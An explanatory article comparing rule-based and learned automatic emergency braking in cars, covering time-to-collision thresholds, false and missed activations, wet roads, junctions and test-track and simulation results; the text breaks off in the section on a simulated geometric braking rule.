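# Rule-based and learned automatic emergency braking compared on adaptability, false alarms and edge cases

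## How an emergency braking system decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Some regulators and manufacturers call it "autonomous" or "advanced" emergency braking. Radar, cameras or both monitor the road ahead, and a computer applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit something. Most systems respond to pedestrians and to slower or stationary cars in the same lane, and some also respond to cars crossing at a junction. The European Union has required AEB on newly registered cars since July 2024. In the United States, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the national road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires it on most cars and light trucks built from September 2029.

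Two other functions use the same sensors. Forward collision warning sounds an alert and shows a symbol, but leaves the braking to the driver. Adaptive cruise control, which the driver switches on, holds a chosen speed and brakes when needed to keep a chosen gap behind the vehicle in front. It works continuously while it is on, whereas AEB stands by on every trip and should almost never act. The American rule requires AEB to warn the driver, brake automatically if the driver does nothing, and add force if the driver presses the pedal too gently to avoid the crash.

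AEB and cruise control differ largely in timing. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove two recent production cars at a stationary dummy car on a Dutch proving ground. Cruise control began to brake mildly at widely scattered moments, in a few runs with more than 3.6 seconds left before impact, and braked hard only in roughly the last second. AEB braked late and went from mild to hard braking almost at once. Cruise control stopped the car in nearly every standard run, with some failures from 80 km/h upwards. AEB stopped it in every run below 40 km/h and less reliably above that. The samples were small, but the results fit AEB's purpose as a backup for a driver who has missed something.

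Drivers often cannot tell from the seat which function has just braked. "Phantom braking", the popular name for braking with nothing ahead, covers both.

### One event, from radar echo to full braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary car in its lane, and the driver is looking at a phone.

The radar sends out a signal whose frequency rises steadily. The echo comes back slightly late, so its frequency differs from that of the outgoing signal. Kapse (2019) explains in *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* that this difference gives the distance to the object, and that the Doppler shift over several sweeps gives its relative speed. A camera measures distance less directly, but its image shows an object's shape, which helps software tell a lorry from a bridge.

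Single measurements are noisy and sometimes false, so the software links them over time into tracks, one per object, each with a position and a speed. Kapse's simulated system merges the readings of two radars with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where each object should be at the next measurement and then corrects the prediction with the new readings. The system then picks the "most important object" from the tracks, in this case the stationary car. A fault at this stage can create a ghost object, a track that matches no real object, and every later calculation then relies on that false track.

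Threat assessment comes next. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance to the object divided by the closing speed:

TTC = distance ÷ (speed of the car − speed of the object)

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a stationary car 69 metres ahead has a time to collision (TTC) of five seconds. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a deliberately simple AEB. It predicts the paths of the car and every detected road user over the next five seconds from their current position, heading, speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and checks whether the car's outline will touch any of the others. If it keeps predicting a collision for more than 0.3 seconds, a final module compares the TTC with two thresholds.

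In a production car, the warning should come before the braking. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the United Nations' technical rule for AEB in cars and vans, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for a car ahead, if the system can anticipate the collision that early. Cellina and colleagues measured a median of about one second between warning and braking. Kapse's warning sounds when the TTC falls to the driver's reaction time plus the time the driver would then need to stop. With illustrative values of 1.2 seconds for reaction time and 4 m/s² for braking, the warning at 50 km/h would sound at a TTC of 4.7 seconds.

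The system built by Betschinske and Peters brakes moderately once the TTC falls below 1.6 seconds and fully once it falls below 0.6 seconds. They took these thresholds from PRE-SAFE, an early commercial system from 2009. In the example, the driver is still holding the phone when the car reaches the first threshold, 22 metres from the stationary car. If moderate braking means 4 m/s² and full braking 9 m/s² (also assumed, and ignoring the brief time the brakes need to build pressure), the car slows to about 25 km/h over the next 1.7 seconds. It then crosses the second threshold with 4.2 metres left and stops about 1.5 metres short of the stationary car.

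The thresholds can also vary with speed. Kapse compares the time to collision with the time the car needs to stop (its speed divided by its deceleration), separately for two stages of partial braking and for full braking. The system therefore brakes earlier at higher speeds. Against a stationary object, the rule triggers at twice the distance the car needs to stop, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed.

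Automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems typically brake only one to two seconds before the calculated crash, because they cannot tell until late whether a driver closing fast on a slower car is about to change lanes. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes this as a basic limit, writing that AEB "cannot robustly know the driver intentions". Seiniger considers an intervention safe once the driver can no longer steer clear.

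### Where learning can enter

An emergency braking system has a perception stage, which finds and tracks objects, and a decision stage, which decides whether to brake for them. Engineers can write either stage by hand or train it on data.

A rule-based controller follows rules that engineers write, and it triggers when a computed quantity such as time to collision (TTC) crosses a set threshold. Real controllers usually combine several conditions. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes a commercial system for junctions that computes a TTC only if the other vehicle's path crosses at between 45 and 135 degrees, that vehicle exceeds 2 metres per second, and the car itself is travelling at between 5 and 60 km/h. The angle condition is meant to prevent triggering during overtaking. To reduce false alarms, the rules in *Analyzing the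 performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) delay partial braking until the last moment at which braking can still prevent the crash, and until the driver has no time left to steer away.

A learned controller gets its decision boundary from data or simulated experience. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Twenty times a second, a neural network uses the last 60 readings of the motion of the car and the road users around it to estimate the probability that the car should brake. The brakes come on if that probability exceeds a threshold. Engineers chose the constraints on training, but the network learned from the data which patterns of movement count as dangerous.

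The phrase "AI braking" is ambiguous. Many cars pair learned object detection with a hand-written braking rule, and if such a car brakes for a shadow, the fault may lie entirely in the learned detector. In Li Auto's controller, the braking decision itself is learned, and it is based on object tracks from the perception stage.

Rule-based and learned systems also differ less sharply than their names suggest. Engineers tune hand-written thresholds against recorded driving, and the learned controller still ends in a threshold that people picked. The practical difference is how many factors can affect the decision to brake. A time-to-collision (TTC) rule reduces a scene to one or two numbers, so it is easy to inspect and predict. A neural network's output can depend on how several road users have moved over the past few seconds, but engineers can't work out exactly when it will brake by reading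 its weights.

### True, false, nuisance and missed activations

A true activation is braking when a collision threatens and the driver is not dealing with it. A false activation is braking when no collision threatens, such as for a ghost object. A missed activation is failing to brake, or braking too late, when a collision threatens. A nuisance activation is braking for a real object that the driver was already dealing with.

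Technical papers mostly use a simpler grid, in which the system either triggered or did not and braking either was or was not required. That grid has no cell for nuisance activations, and how it classifies an event depends on what "required" means. Betschinske and Peters find three meanings in the literature. Braking may count as required if the driver would have wanted it, if the situation was dangerous by some objective measure, or if a collision would otherwise have happened. For example, a driver follows a car that is slowing to turn off and plans to pass behind it with a metre to spare, but AEB brakes. The driver did not want the braking and there would have been no collision without it, so the activation is false by two of the meanings. By the measure of danger it may well be true, since the gap was small and closing.

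People disagree about whether a car was right to brake even when they watch the same recording. Betschinske and Peters ran their simple AEB over drone recordings of real traffic and had three people with a background in automotive engineering judge 204 of the resulting brake events. All three agreed on whether the braking was justified in 73% of them. They saw only replays from above, which probably lowered the agreement. A conservative automatic test, which checked whether the car would have hit the object had it not slowed, classed 168 of the 204 as false activations. This is weak evidence about production cars, whose logic is far more refined. Nearly 36,000 km of driving on open motorway produced no brake events that the researchers could evaluate, while 602 km at urban junctions produced 169. A rule that assumes each road user will keep moving as they are now works well where traffic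 flows in parallel, but badly where people turn, yield and deliberately pass close to each other.

Regulators have also had to define false braking. Under the United Nations text, designers should avoid automatic braking where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision", a standard based on the driver's view. Under the American rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the online federal code, a car fails a false-activation test if automatic braking adds at least 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to what manual braking would produce.

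### Moving the threshold

A higher TTC threshold makes the system brake earlier. This avoids more crashes but also causes more braking in situations that would have resolved themselves, because they have more time to change. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a 2019 study in which Haus, Sherony and Gabler applied theoretical AEB systems to American pedestrian crash data. The share of crashes avoided rose as the TTC threshold increased and as the system's delay decreased. According to the review, too high a threshold makes a system hypersensitive. Unlike a higher threshold, a shorter delay gives the system more time to brake without requiring an earlier decision.

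*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) gives figures for the trade-off between catching collisions and raising false alarms. It adds a camera-based braking rule to a learned driving model that had lost points in a simulated driving competition, mostly by running into slower cars. The rule's first setting triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb. The rule used rectangles drawn around vehicles in the camera image, and when a car is at an angle, the rectangle's lower corners stick out past its wheels and into the planned path.

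In contrast, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake for automated vehicles that accepts missed collisions to keep false alarms low. In simulations of something crossing the vehicle's path, it braked in 799 of the 71,497 trials that needed no braking (1.12%) and missed 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have prevented. The designers argue that this setting suits a last resort because they expect the main driving system to deal first with any crossing object that stays visible for a while.

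According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers tune production AEB for an extremely low rate of false activations because hard braking in the last seconds is frightening and raises the risk of a rear-end crash. They accept more missed activations as a result. The paper proposes braking earlier and more smoothly. False alarms would then do less harm, so designers could accept more of them in return for fewer misses.

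None of these adjustments reduces both misses and false alarms. Changing a threshold, whether on TTC or on a learned probability, trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing one without increasing the other takes better measurements or a better decision boundary. For the parked cars, shrinking the lower edge of the rectangle, one of the adjustments tried in GatedVLA, changes what the rule measures, whereas a stricter trigger would also have missed some real collisions. The case for learned controllers rests on the claim that they find a better boundary from the same measurements.

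### Adaptability, in three senses, and edge cases

Writers on AEB use "adaptable" for three abilities that have little to do with each other.

Adaptability includes adjusting to conditions such as a wet road. If the car travelling at 50 km/h in the earlier example can brake at only 5 m/s², the first stage works as before because it needs only 4 m/s². The second stage still begins at 25 km/h with 4.2 metres left, but the car now needs 4.9 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 9 km/h. To avoid this, the system must brake earlier, which requires an estimate of grip. Neither approach makes this adjustment automatically. Kapse's formula could account for grip in the deceleration it uses to calculate stopping time. The inputs that Wang and colleagues list for the learned controller are position, speed, acceleration and heading, with no direct measure of grip.

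Official tests require little of these systems outside dry conditions. The United Nations regulation's stopping requirements apply to dry roads, and on other surfaces the system need only keep working without drastically changing its strategy. American tests take place on a dry surface with no rain or fog, according to eCFR.

AEB systems also respond to the driver's actions, which reduces unnecessary braking but can make them fail to brake when they should. Under the UN regulation, a driver must be able to interrupt the braking by a positive action, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator, and the manufacturer must list which actions count. Some systems treat steering as a sign that the driver is alert and suppress the brakes, so Cellina and colleagues told their test drivers to steer as little as possible. They also found that speed in the approach to the target varied about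 six times as much in failed AEB runs as in successful ones. The comparison covered only five failures and seven successes, so it shows an association at most, but it raises the possibility that unsteady use of the accelerator can keep AEB from acting.

The third sense is adjusting to new data after sale. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which customers' cars collect driving data, engineers retrain the network and check it in simulation, and an over-the-air update sends the new version back to the fleet. The network improves between versions and does not learn from its own driver on the road. A manufacturer can also send new thresholds to a rule-based controller, but an engineer has to notice the problem, understand it and write the change, while retraining can use thousands of recorded cases that nobody has put into words.

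An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the design and tests did not cover. Some edge cases come from the rules themselves. The simple AEB that Betschinske and Peters built discards any object that seems to be sliding sideways at more than 12 degrees, because in their recordings such a reading was usually a data error. It also ignores oncoming vehicles. These filters are sensible ways to cut false alarms, but they would make the system miss a car skidding across the lane or driving on the wrong side. The junction system assigns no time to collision (TTC) to a vehicle crossing at 44 degrees. A learned controller has no such written exclusions, but its training data can lack the same situations, and that gap is harder to find because no line of code marks it.

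### Why rare emergencies make false alarms hard to avoid

Even with a low error rate, most of a system's activations can be false, because real emergencies are so rare. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 500,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 10,000 hours of driving, or 36 million seconds. A controller that decides 20 times a second makes 720 million decisions for each emergency.

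Even if the controller triggered falsely only once in 100 million decisions, it would still produce about seven false activations for every real one. To reach a hundred real activations for each false one, it could make only about one false activation in 72 billion decisions. Wang and colleagues report a ratio above 100 to 1 for Li Auto's controller, from a trial in which it recorded its decisions without applying the brakes.

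The 1.12% false-alarm rate in the crossing simulations is about one false alarm in 89 harmless crossings. If everyday crossings resembled the simulated ones, a commuter could pass that many in a week.

The calculation wrongly treats successive decisions as independent. At 50 km/h a car moves 70 centimetres between decisions, so each decision is based on almost the same scene as the last. If an overhead sign produces a false track, the track will probably still be there a twentieth of a second later, and the next 20 wrong decisions may belong to a single activation. There are therefore fewer separate errors than the raw rate implies.

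Dependence between errors also weakens the standard defence against false alarms, which is to wait for confirmation before braking. A 0.3-second wait covers about six decisions. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, all six would be wrong once in a billion billion times. Real errors often persist from one decision to the next, so the delay removes only the brief ones. Persistent errors also tend to recur in the same places. A sign or bridge that triggers false braking in one car is likely to do so in the next car of the same model, and a driver who passes it every morning may experience false activations far more often than the fleet average.

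## A time-to-collision controller and its record on the road

A rule-based controller needs a trigger point, and the obvious choice is the last moment at which braking can still prevent the crash. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Dividing that distance by v gives the time to collision (TTC) at which braking must begin for the car to stop just short of a stationary object:

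TTC to brake = v ÷ (2 × a)

At 50 km/h, on a dry road that allows 9 m/s², a car must start braking when the time to collision is 0.77 seconds, which is 10.7 metres from the object. This ignores the time the brakes need to respond. The limit grows in proportion to speed, from 0.31 seconds at 20 km/h to 1.54 seconds at 100 km/h, so a single fixed threshold is right for only one speed. The commercial junction system in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* requests braking at 1.5 seconds at every speed it covers, so at 20 km/h it acts about 1.2 seconds earlier than physically necessary.

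If the object is moving at a steady speed, v becomes the closing speed. The formula fails when the car ahead is braking. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 7 m/s² while the driver behind does nothing. At first the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. To avoid a collision, the rear car must start braking at 9 m/s² within 1.30 seconds. A rule that uses only the current closing speed triggers after 1.55 seconds, and the rear car hits the other at about 29 km/h.

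One remedy is to include both cars' accelerations in the prediction. Another is to compare stopping distances, as an older Mazda rule did. It subtracted the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's, added a margin and allowances for delay, and braked when the gap fell below the total. The rule was designed to prevent even extreme collisions, such as when the car ahead brakes hard without warning, so it also intervened in normal driving, and drivers became desensitised to its frequent warnings.

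### Wet roads and slow brakes

On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of deceleration, a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake 0.77 seconds before collision hits the object at 33 km/h. It would have needed 19.3 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at 1.39 seconds. The impact speed is v × √(1 − actual deceleration ÷ assumed deceleration), where v is the original speed. If a rule assumes 9 m/s² and the road allows 5, the car hits the object at two-thirds of its original speed, whatever that speed is.

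Brakes also need time to build force. The simulations in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* use a dead time of 0.2 seconds, followed by a rise towards full braking that takes about another 0.15 seconds. The combined effect is roughly that of travelling for 0.3 seconds at full speed before braking at full strength. With the delay included, the limit becomes:

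TTC to brake = v ÷ (2 × a) + delay

A delay of 0.3 seconds raises the threshold at 50 km/h from 0.77 to 1.07 seconds. A controller that ignored the delay would let the car hit the object at 31 km/h on a dry road, which is almost as bad as ignoring the rain. The delay matters proportionally most at low speed, and at 20 km/h it doubles the threshold.

### The last moment to steer

A driver can also avoid a stationary car by steering around it. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate covers a distance of half that rate times the square of the time. For a sideways shift of y metres, the last moment to steer is therefore:

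TTC to steer = √(2 × y ÷ sideways acceleration)

In this formula, the time needed to swerve does not depend on speed. In a hard swerve at 7 m/s², the driver needs 0.72 seconds to move 1.8 metres sideways, about the width of a car. Real cars take a moment to build up sideways acceleration, so the last moment to swerve comes slightly earlier.

The braking limit rises with speed and the steering limit does not, so the two are equal at roughly 46 km/h with these values. Below that speed, the system can wait until the driver has no room left to steer and still prevent the crash. Above it, the system has to brake while the driver could still steer clear if it is to prevent the crash completely. At 100 km/h, the car must start braking 1.54 seconds before the collision, but the driver can swerve until 0.72 seconds before it, and the car covers 23 metres in between. Seiniger's objection that the system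 cannot know what the driver intends applies to those 23 metres.

The crossing point falls to 33 km/h if the obstacle blocks only half of the car's width, because the driver then needs to move just 0.9 metres sideways. On the wet road, it falls to about 35 km/h if grip for braking and grip for steering fall in the same proportion. Both cases widen the range of speeds at which the designer must choose between braking when the driver was about to swerve and accepting a collision.

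### How engineers adjust the rule

The braking formula can be used to adjust the threshold for grip. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* describes a design by Jeon and colleagues that replaces the usual fixed threshold of about two seconds with v ÷ (2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. The threshold therefore rises as the road gets slipperier. Track experiments gave promising results, but the researchers supplied friction as a fixed value. The design also applies full braking as soon as the car crosses the threshold.

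Friction is hard to measure before an emergency. The junction study models a Pirelli tyre with built-in sensors, but these can estimate the available grip only after the car has started braking, which is too late to decide when to start. The study therefore also assumes a digital map of road friction, compiled from tyre data from cars that have already driven the road and sent over 5G. If the map wrongly shows a wet road, the car brakes 0.62 seconds too early at 50 km/h, and if it wrongly shows a dry one, the car hits the obstacle at 33 km/h.

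Many engineers handle the conflict between braking and steering by delaying braking. Early AEB systems considered only the TTC and whether the driver was braking, according to *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022). More mature systems may also consider whether the driver could still steer away comfortably, and delay braking until steering away would need more sideways acceleration than drivers normally accept. The delay reduces both false and nuisance activations.

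Comfortable steering takes longer than an emergency swerve, so the comfort check lets the car brake earlier than the hard-swerve limit does. If drivers accept a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² (an illustrative value), their last chance to steer away comfortably comes 1.10 seconds before collision. A system that waits until then to brake can still avoid the crash entirely at speeds up to about 71 km/h on a dry road, ignoring brake delay. Above that speed, the check reduces nuisance activations but also reduces safety somewhat.

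Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg extended the idea in 2010. Their method, as summarised in the corridor study, treats the car as a rectangle and the other object as a polygon, works out which braking, steering and accelerating manoeuvres would still avoid contact, and brakes when none remain. The decision stage uses geometry and physics that engineers write by hand, with nothing learned. To suppress false alarms at junctions, Gelso and Sjöberg later used road geometry to predict how the car ahead would slow down. They tested the method on recordings from euroFOT, a European field trial.

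Simulation alone cannot easily establish how much such a delay reduces safety. Olleja and colleagues built a basic AEB and one with a comfort check, and ran both on crashes from three sources. The first source was German motorway crashes that investigators had reconstructed in detail. For the other two, the researchers created artificial crashes from drone recordings of German motorways and from recordings by instrumented cars in the United States, assuming that the following driver had fallen asleep. Impact speeds differed substantially between the real and the artificial crashes, both with and without AEB. The driving recordings contained far fewer cases of a fast car catching up with a much slower one, which is where the steering limit matters most.

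Staged braking is a compromise between acting early and waiting. At low speed, one scheme in the junction study brakes fully once the car reaches the last moment to brake. At high speed, it brakes partially from that moment until the last moment to steer, and fully after that. From 100 km/h on a dry road, full braking at a time to collision of 1.54 seconds stops the car before impact, while waiting until 0.72 seconds leads to an impact at 73 km/h. Partial braking at an assumed 4 m/s² between those two points lowers the impact speed to 58 km/h, by which time the car has lost about two-thirds of its kinetic energy. The driver can also still swerve during partial braking, because tyres that could brake at 9 m/s² have about 8 m/s² of grip left for steering while braking at 4 m/s².

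Another scheme from the same study brakes at 3 m/s² once the TTC falls to 2.0 seconds, at 6 m/s² from 1.6 seconds and at 10 m/s² from 0.7 seconds. Ignoring delays, a car at 50 km/h stops about seven metres short of a stationary obstacle without reaching the hardest stage, while a car at 100 km/h hits it at about 33 km/h. Because the thresholds are the same at every speed, the scheme leaves room to spare in town but brakes too late on a fast road.

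The same brake force gives a 12,500 kg truck only 44% of the deceleration it gives a 5,500 kg one, so a threshold that suits an empty truck may trigger braking too late when the truck is full. Lai and Huang (2027), in *Comparison of Two Distinct Automatic Emergency Braking Control Strategies for Heavy Vehicles*, simulated a truck at both weights with a TTC rule and with an algorithm fitted to professional drivers. In tests against a stationary vehicle, a slow one and a braking one, the driver-fitted algorithm coped better with the change in load. It stopped a truck approaching a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h 11.5 metres short when empty and 11.2 metres short when full. Behind a vehicle braking at 0.4 g from 50 km/h, the gaps were 3.1 metres when empty and 2.5 metres when full.

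The driver-fitted algorithm lies between the rule-based and learned approaches. Its braking behaviour comes from data from people, but a neural network that decides from raw motion would rely much more on learning. The comparison also covers only one kind of error, because all three situations call for braking. A truck that stops 11 metres short has braked earlier than it strictly needed to, and on a real road, braking that early would also cause more nuisance activations.

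### Crash statistics

Most production systems derive from these rules. The corridor study describes production AEB algorithms as dealing mainly with motion along the road and working from a list of tracked objects. Cameras and learned object detection may produce that list, so crash statistics reflect the whole system, not just the braking rule.

By the best-known estimates, AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes. *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a report from the American Automobile Association (AAA), cites NHTSA studies that found a reduction of up to 49%, and a 2019 study from a federal transport office in which low-speed AEB reduced collisions by 38%. *Braking Bad*, a 2022 AAA press release, cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, for a figure of 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes. These estimates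 come from cars built before the current generation. Cars with AEB normally also have forward collision warning, and some of the benefit comes from drivers who heard the alert and braked themselves.

AEB has its strongest record in rear-end crashes, which are common but mostly survivable. They made up 32% of American crashes in 2019, according to AAA, so halving them would cut the total by about a sixth. It would reduce deaths by less, because rear-end collisions were only 7.2% of fatal crashes in 2017, according to Olleja and colleagues. AAA's 2022 release attributes nearly 40% of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles to cars hit side-on at junctions and cars turning left across oncoming traffic.

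Crash records also contain little information about unnecessary braking, which regulators mostly learn about from drivers' complaints. A system could halve rear-end crashes and still brake unnecessarily far more often than it prevents a collision.

### Old and new cars on the test track

For its 2024 report, AAA compared three mid-size SUVs from 2017 and 2018 with their 2024 successors, a Jeep Grand Cherokee, a Nissan Rogue and a Subaru Outback. Before testing, it gave the old cars new tyres, new brakes and the latest available software. Test drivers then approached a soft dummy car parked in the lane, five times at each of 19, 40 and 56 km/h (12, 25 and 35 mph). They held the speed steady until the warning, then took their foot off the accelerator and did not brake.

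The old cars avoided the dummy in 23 of 45 runs (51%), and the new ones did so in all 45. The old cars' success rate fell from 73% at the lowest speed to 47% and then 33% at the higher speeds, as the v ÷ 2a limit predicts for systems that do not brake early or hard enough as speed rises. Among the old models, the Subaru avoided a collision in all 15 of its runs, the Nissan in 5 of 15 and the Jeep in 3 of 15.

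AAA also recorded when each car began to brake. The table shows averages over the five runs at 56 km/h. The decelerations are calculated from AAA's distances and speeds, and are averages from the start of braking until the car stopped or hit the dummy.

| Car | TTC when braking began | Average deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2017 | 1.12 s | 3.5 m/s² | Hit at 39 km/h |
| Jeep, 2024 | 1.15 s | 7.8 m/s² | Stopped 2.1 m short |
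| Nissan, 2018 | 1.11 s | 3.4 m/s² | Hit at 41 km/h |
| Nissan, 2024 | 1.80 s | 4.6 m/s² | Stopped 1.6 m short |
| Subaru, 2018 | 1.90 s | 4.4 m/s² | Stopped 1.2 m short |
| Subaru, 2024 | 1.93 s | 4.4 m/s² | Stopped 2.1 m short |

The two Jeeps began to brake at almost the same moment, but the new one braked more than twice as hard. Nissan mainly started braking earlier, by 0.7 seconds. Subaru had been braking early and moderately since at least 2018. AEB can therefore improve without an earlier trigger, and the Jeep's improvement did not reduce the time the driver had to steer away.

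At this speed, a collision is physically avoidable down to a time to collision of 0.87 seconds by braking at 9 m/s² and 0.72 seconds by steering, so all six cars began to brake while the driver could still have swerved. The new Nissan began to brake at almost the same moment as it warned the driver, which left no time to react. Both Subarus warned about a second before braking.

AAA then raised the speed for the cars that had passed. At 72 km/h (45 mph) the new Nissan and both Subarus stopped in time in every run, although the Nissan twice stopped about five centimetres from the dummy. The new Jeep hit it in all five runs, at 8 km/h or less. At 89 km/h (55 mph) no car stopped in time. The Nissan neither warned nor braked in two attempts, and the driver had to swerve both times. The new Subaru hit the dummy in all five runs, at an average of 32 km/h.

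In one of those runs the Subaru began braking at a TTC of 2.6 seconds, 64 metres from the dummy. At 9 m/s² it would have needed 34 metres to stop, but it slowed at an average of only 4.7 m/s² and hit the dummy at 13 km/h. In another run it began braking at 1.2 seconds, which was too late even for full braking. The failures at this speed therefore came from both gentle braking and late detection. A staged rule brakes gently at first, while late detection comes from the perception stage or from the checks a track must pass before the rule uses it.

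The test was narrow, with one example of each model, five runs per speed, a stationary target and a straight, flat track. AAA did not measure false activations. A manufacturer could match the 2024 results by making its cars brake earlier and harder, and AAA's figures would not include any resulting increase in false activations.

Regulators and insurers have set stricter requirements for AEB since the old cars were built. In 2016, twenty manufacturers voluntarily pledged to fit AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles. A system qualified if it cut speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A car could therefore meet the pledge and still hit the test target. The federal standard will require cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), although NHTSA is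 seeking to postpone the deadline from 2029 to 2031.

The manufacturers met the pledge's last target, for vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds, in 2026. In 2024, IIHS had replaced its original test with one at higher speeds that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026) reported in October that marginal and poor ratings were common in IIHS's tests of cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. The presence of AEB in a vehicle is therefore a weak indicator of how well it brakes.

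### Junctions and darkness

In AAA's 2022 junction tests, the test cars crashed every time, both when driving towards the side of a crossing car and when turning left in front of an oncoming one. The same cars avoided 17 of 20 collisions with a stationary car at 30 mph (48 km/h).

AAA repeated its tests with four 2026 models, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). All four avoided a collision in the standardised left-turn tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into the test car's path.

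Turning cars are difficult for any rule that waits until an object enters the lane. A car turning across the road at 20 km/h takes about 1.4 seconds to clear a lane 3.5 metres wide, measured from when its nose crosses the centre line until its tail leaves the lane. An approaching car travelling at 50 km/h and due to arrive within the first 1.07 seconds will hit it even if it brakes the instant the nose crosses the line, because of its braking distance and brake delay. The system therefore has to predict the turn earlier from the other car's speed, heading or position, when most oncoming cars moving in a similar way may still go straight on or wait. It is unclear from AAA's result whether the three cars failed to track the turning vehicle, predicted its path too late or excluded such cases by design. But the contrast with the standardised test suggests that manufacturers had prepared for the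 manoeuvre that testers normally use.

Pedestrians can also appear late, and darkness makes the problem worse. American crashes killed an estimated 7,314 pedestrians in 2023, according to the AASHTO Journal article *AAA*. Most pedestrian deaths occur at night, when cameras have less light. IIHS introduced its pedestrian test in 2019 and later added night-time runs. AAA (2025) tested 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) by day and by night, using an adult dummy that crossed at a right angle in ordinary or high-visibility clothing. Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive engineering research, called recent improvements promising but said more work remained.

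Darkness shortens the distance at which the perception stage detects a pedestrian, but it does not change the braking formulas. If the detection distance is shorter than the car's stopping distance, no threshold can prevent the collision. On a dry road, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs about 10 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 34 metres from 80 km/h. Better detection helps both rule-based and learned controllers.

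### A geometric rule in simulation

Track tests record what a production car does but not why. The corridor study, published in November 2026 by researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, gives a complete braking rule with its thresholds and tests it in hundreds of thousands of simulated encounters. Hand-written steps group LiDAR (laser) measurements into objects, track them and decide whether to brake. None of these steps is learned, though the planned path comes from the vehicle's main driving system. The brake is a backup for an automated vehicle at 3 to 30 km/h, so the results do not transfer directly to a driver-assistance system on a fast road.

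The rule first calculates the strip of road the vehicle will occupy. It moves the vehicle's four corners along the planned path and takes the outermost line they trace, because a vehicle sweeps a wider strip on a tight bend than on a straight road. The researchers tested this with a cylinder at the outer edge of the strip, on bends with radii from 6 to 26 metres and on a straight road. With the full strip, the vehicle detected the cylinder and stopped in every trial. A simpler four-sided region also detected it every time, but often too late, and 36.1% of the trials ended in a collision. A strip traced by the rear corners alone missed the cylinder in 57.7% of the trials. Even a braking rule with perfect timing would have failed in those cases, because the cylinder was outside the area the system checked.

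Once an object is inside the strip, several conditions can trigger the brakes:

- A newly detected object lies within stopping distance for two successive scans, or is already very close and blocks much of the path. This condition uses position alone, since the system cannot yet measure the object's speed reliably.
- The system has a speed estimate, expects the object to be in the way when the vehicle arrives, and calculates for three successive scans that it must brake now. It bases this on the time left before full braking must begin, and on the required deceleration as a share of the available 7.5 m/s².
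- Neither condition is met in full, but a combined score from position and urgency stays above 0.89 for two scans.

At ten scans per second, each confirmation takes between a tenth and a fifth of a second after the first detection, which uses up part of the time the braking formula allows.

The researchers ran 200,000 trials in which a vehicle ahead braked and 200,000 in which a small object crossed the path. For each trial, they calculated whether a collision would have happened without braking, and whether an ideal system that braked at the first possible moment could have prevented it. They counted misses only among the preventable collisions.

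Behind a braking vehicle, the rule failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 preventable collisions, or 0.05%. All 75 were slow approaches to a vehicle that had already stopped. The rule brakes as late as physics allows, which leaves almost no margin at walking pace, when a driver would stop early. At 3 km/h, the required deceleration reaches 7.5 m/s² only when the gap is less than five centimetres, but the vehicle covers more than eight centimetres between scans, so it can collide before the next scan. The measurements in the simulation also had random errors of about half a metre.

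The lead-vehicle trials give almost no information about false activations. Only 18 of the 200,000 trials were harmless, and the rule braked unnecessarily in 4 of them, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Harmless trials were rare because every trial put a braking vehicle no more than 15 metres ahead and kept the speed of the vehicle behind constant.

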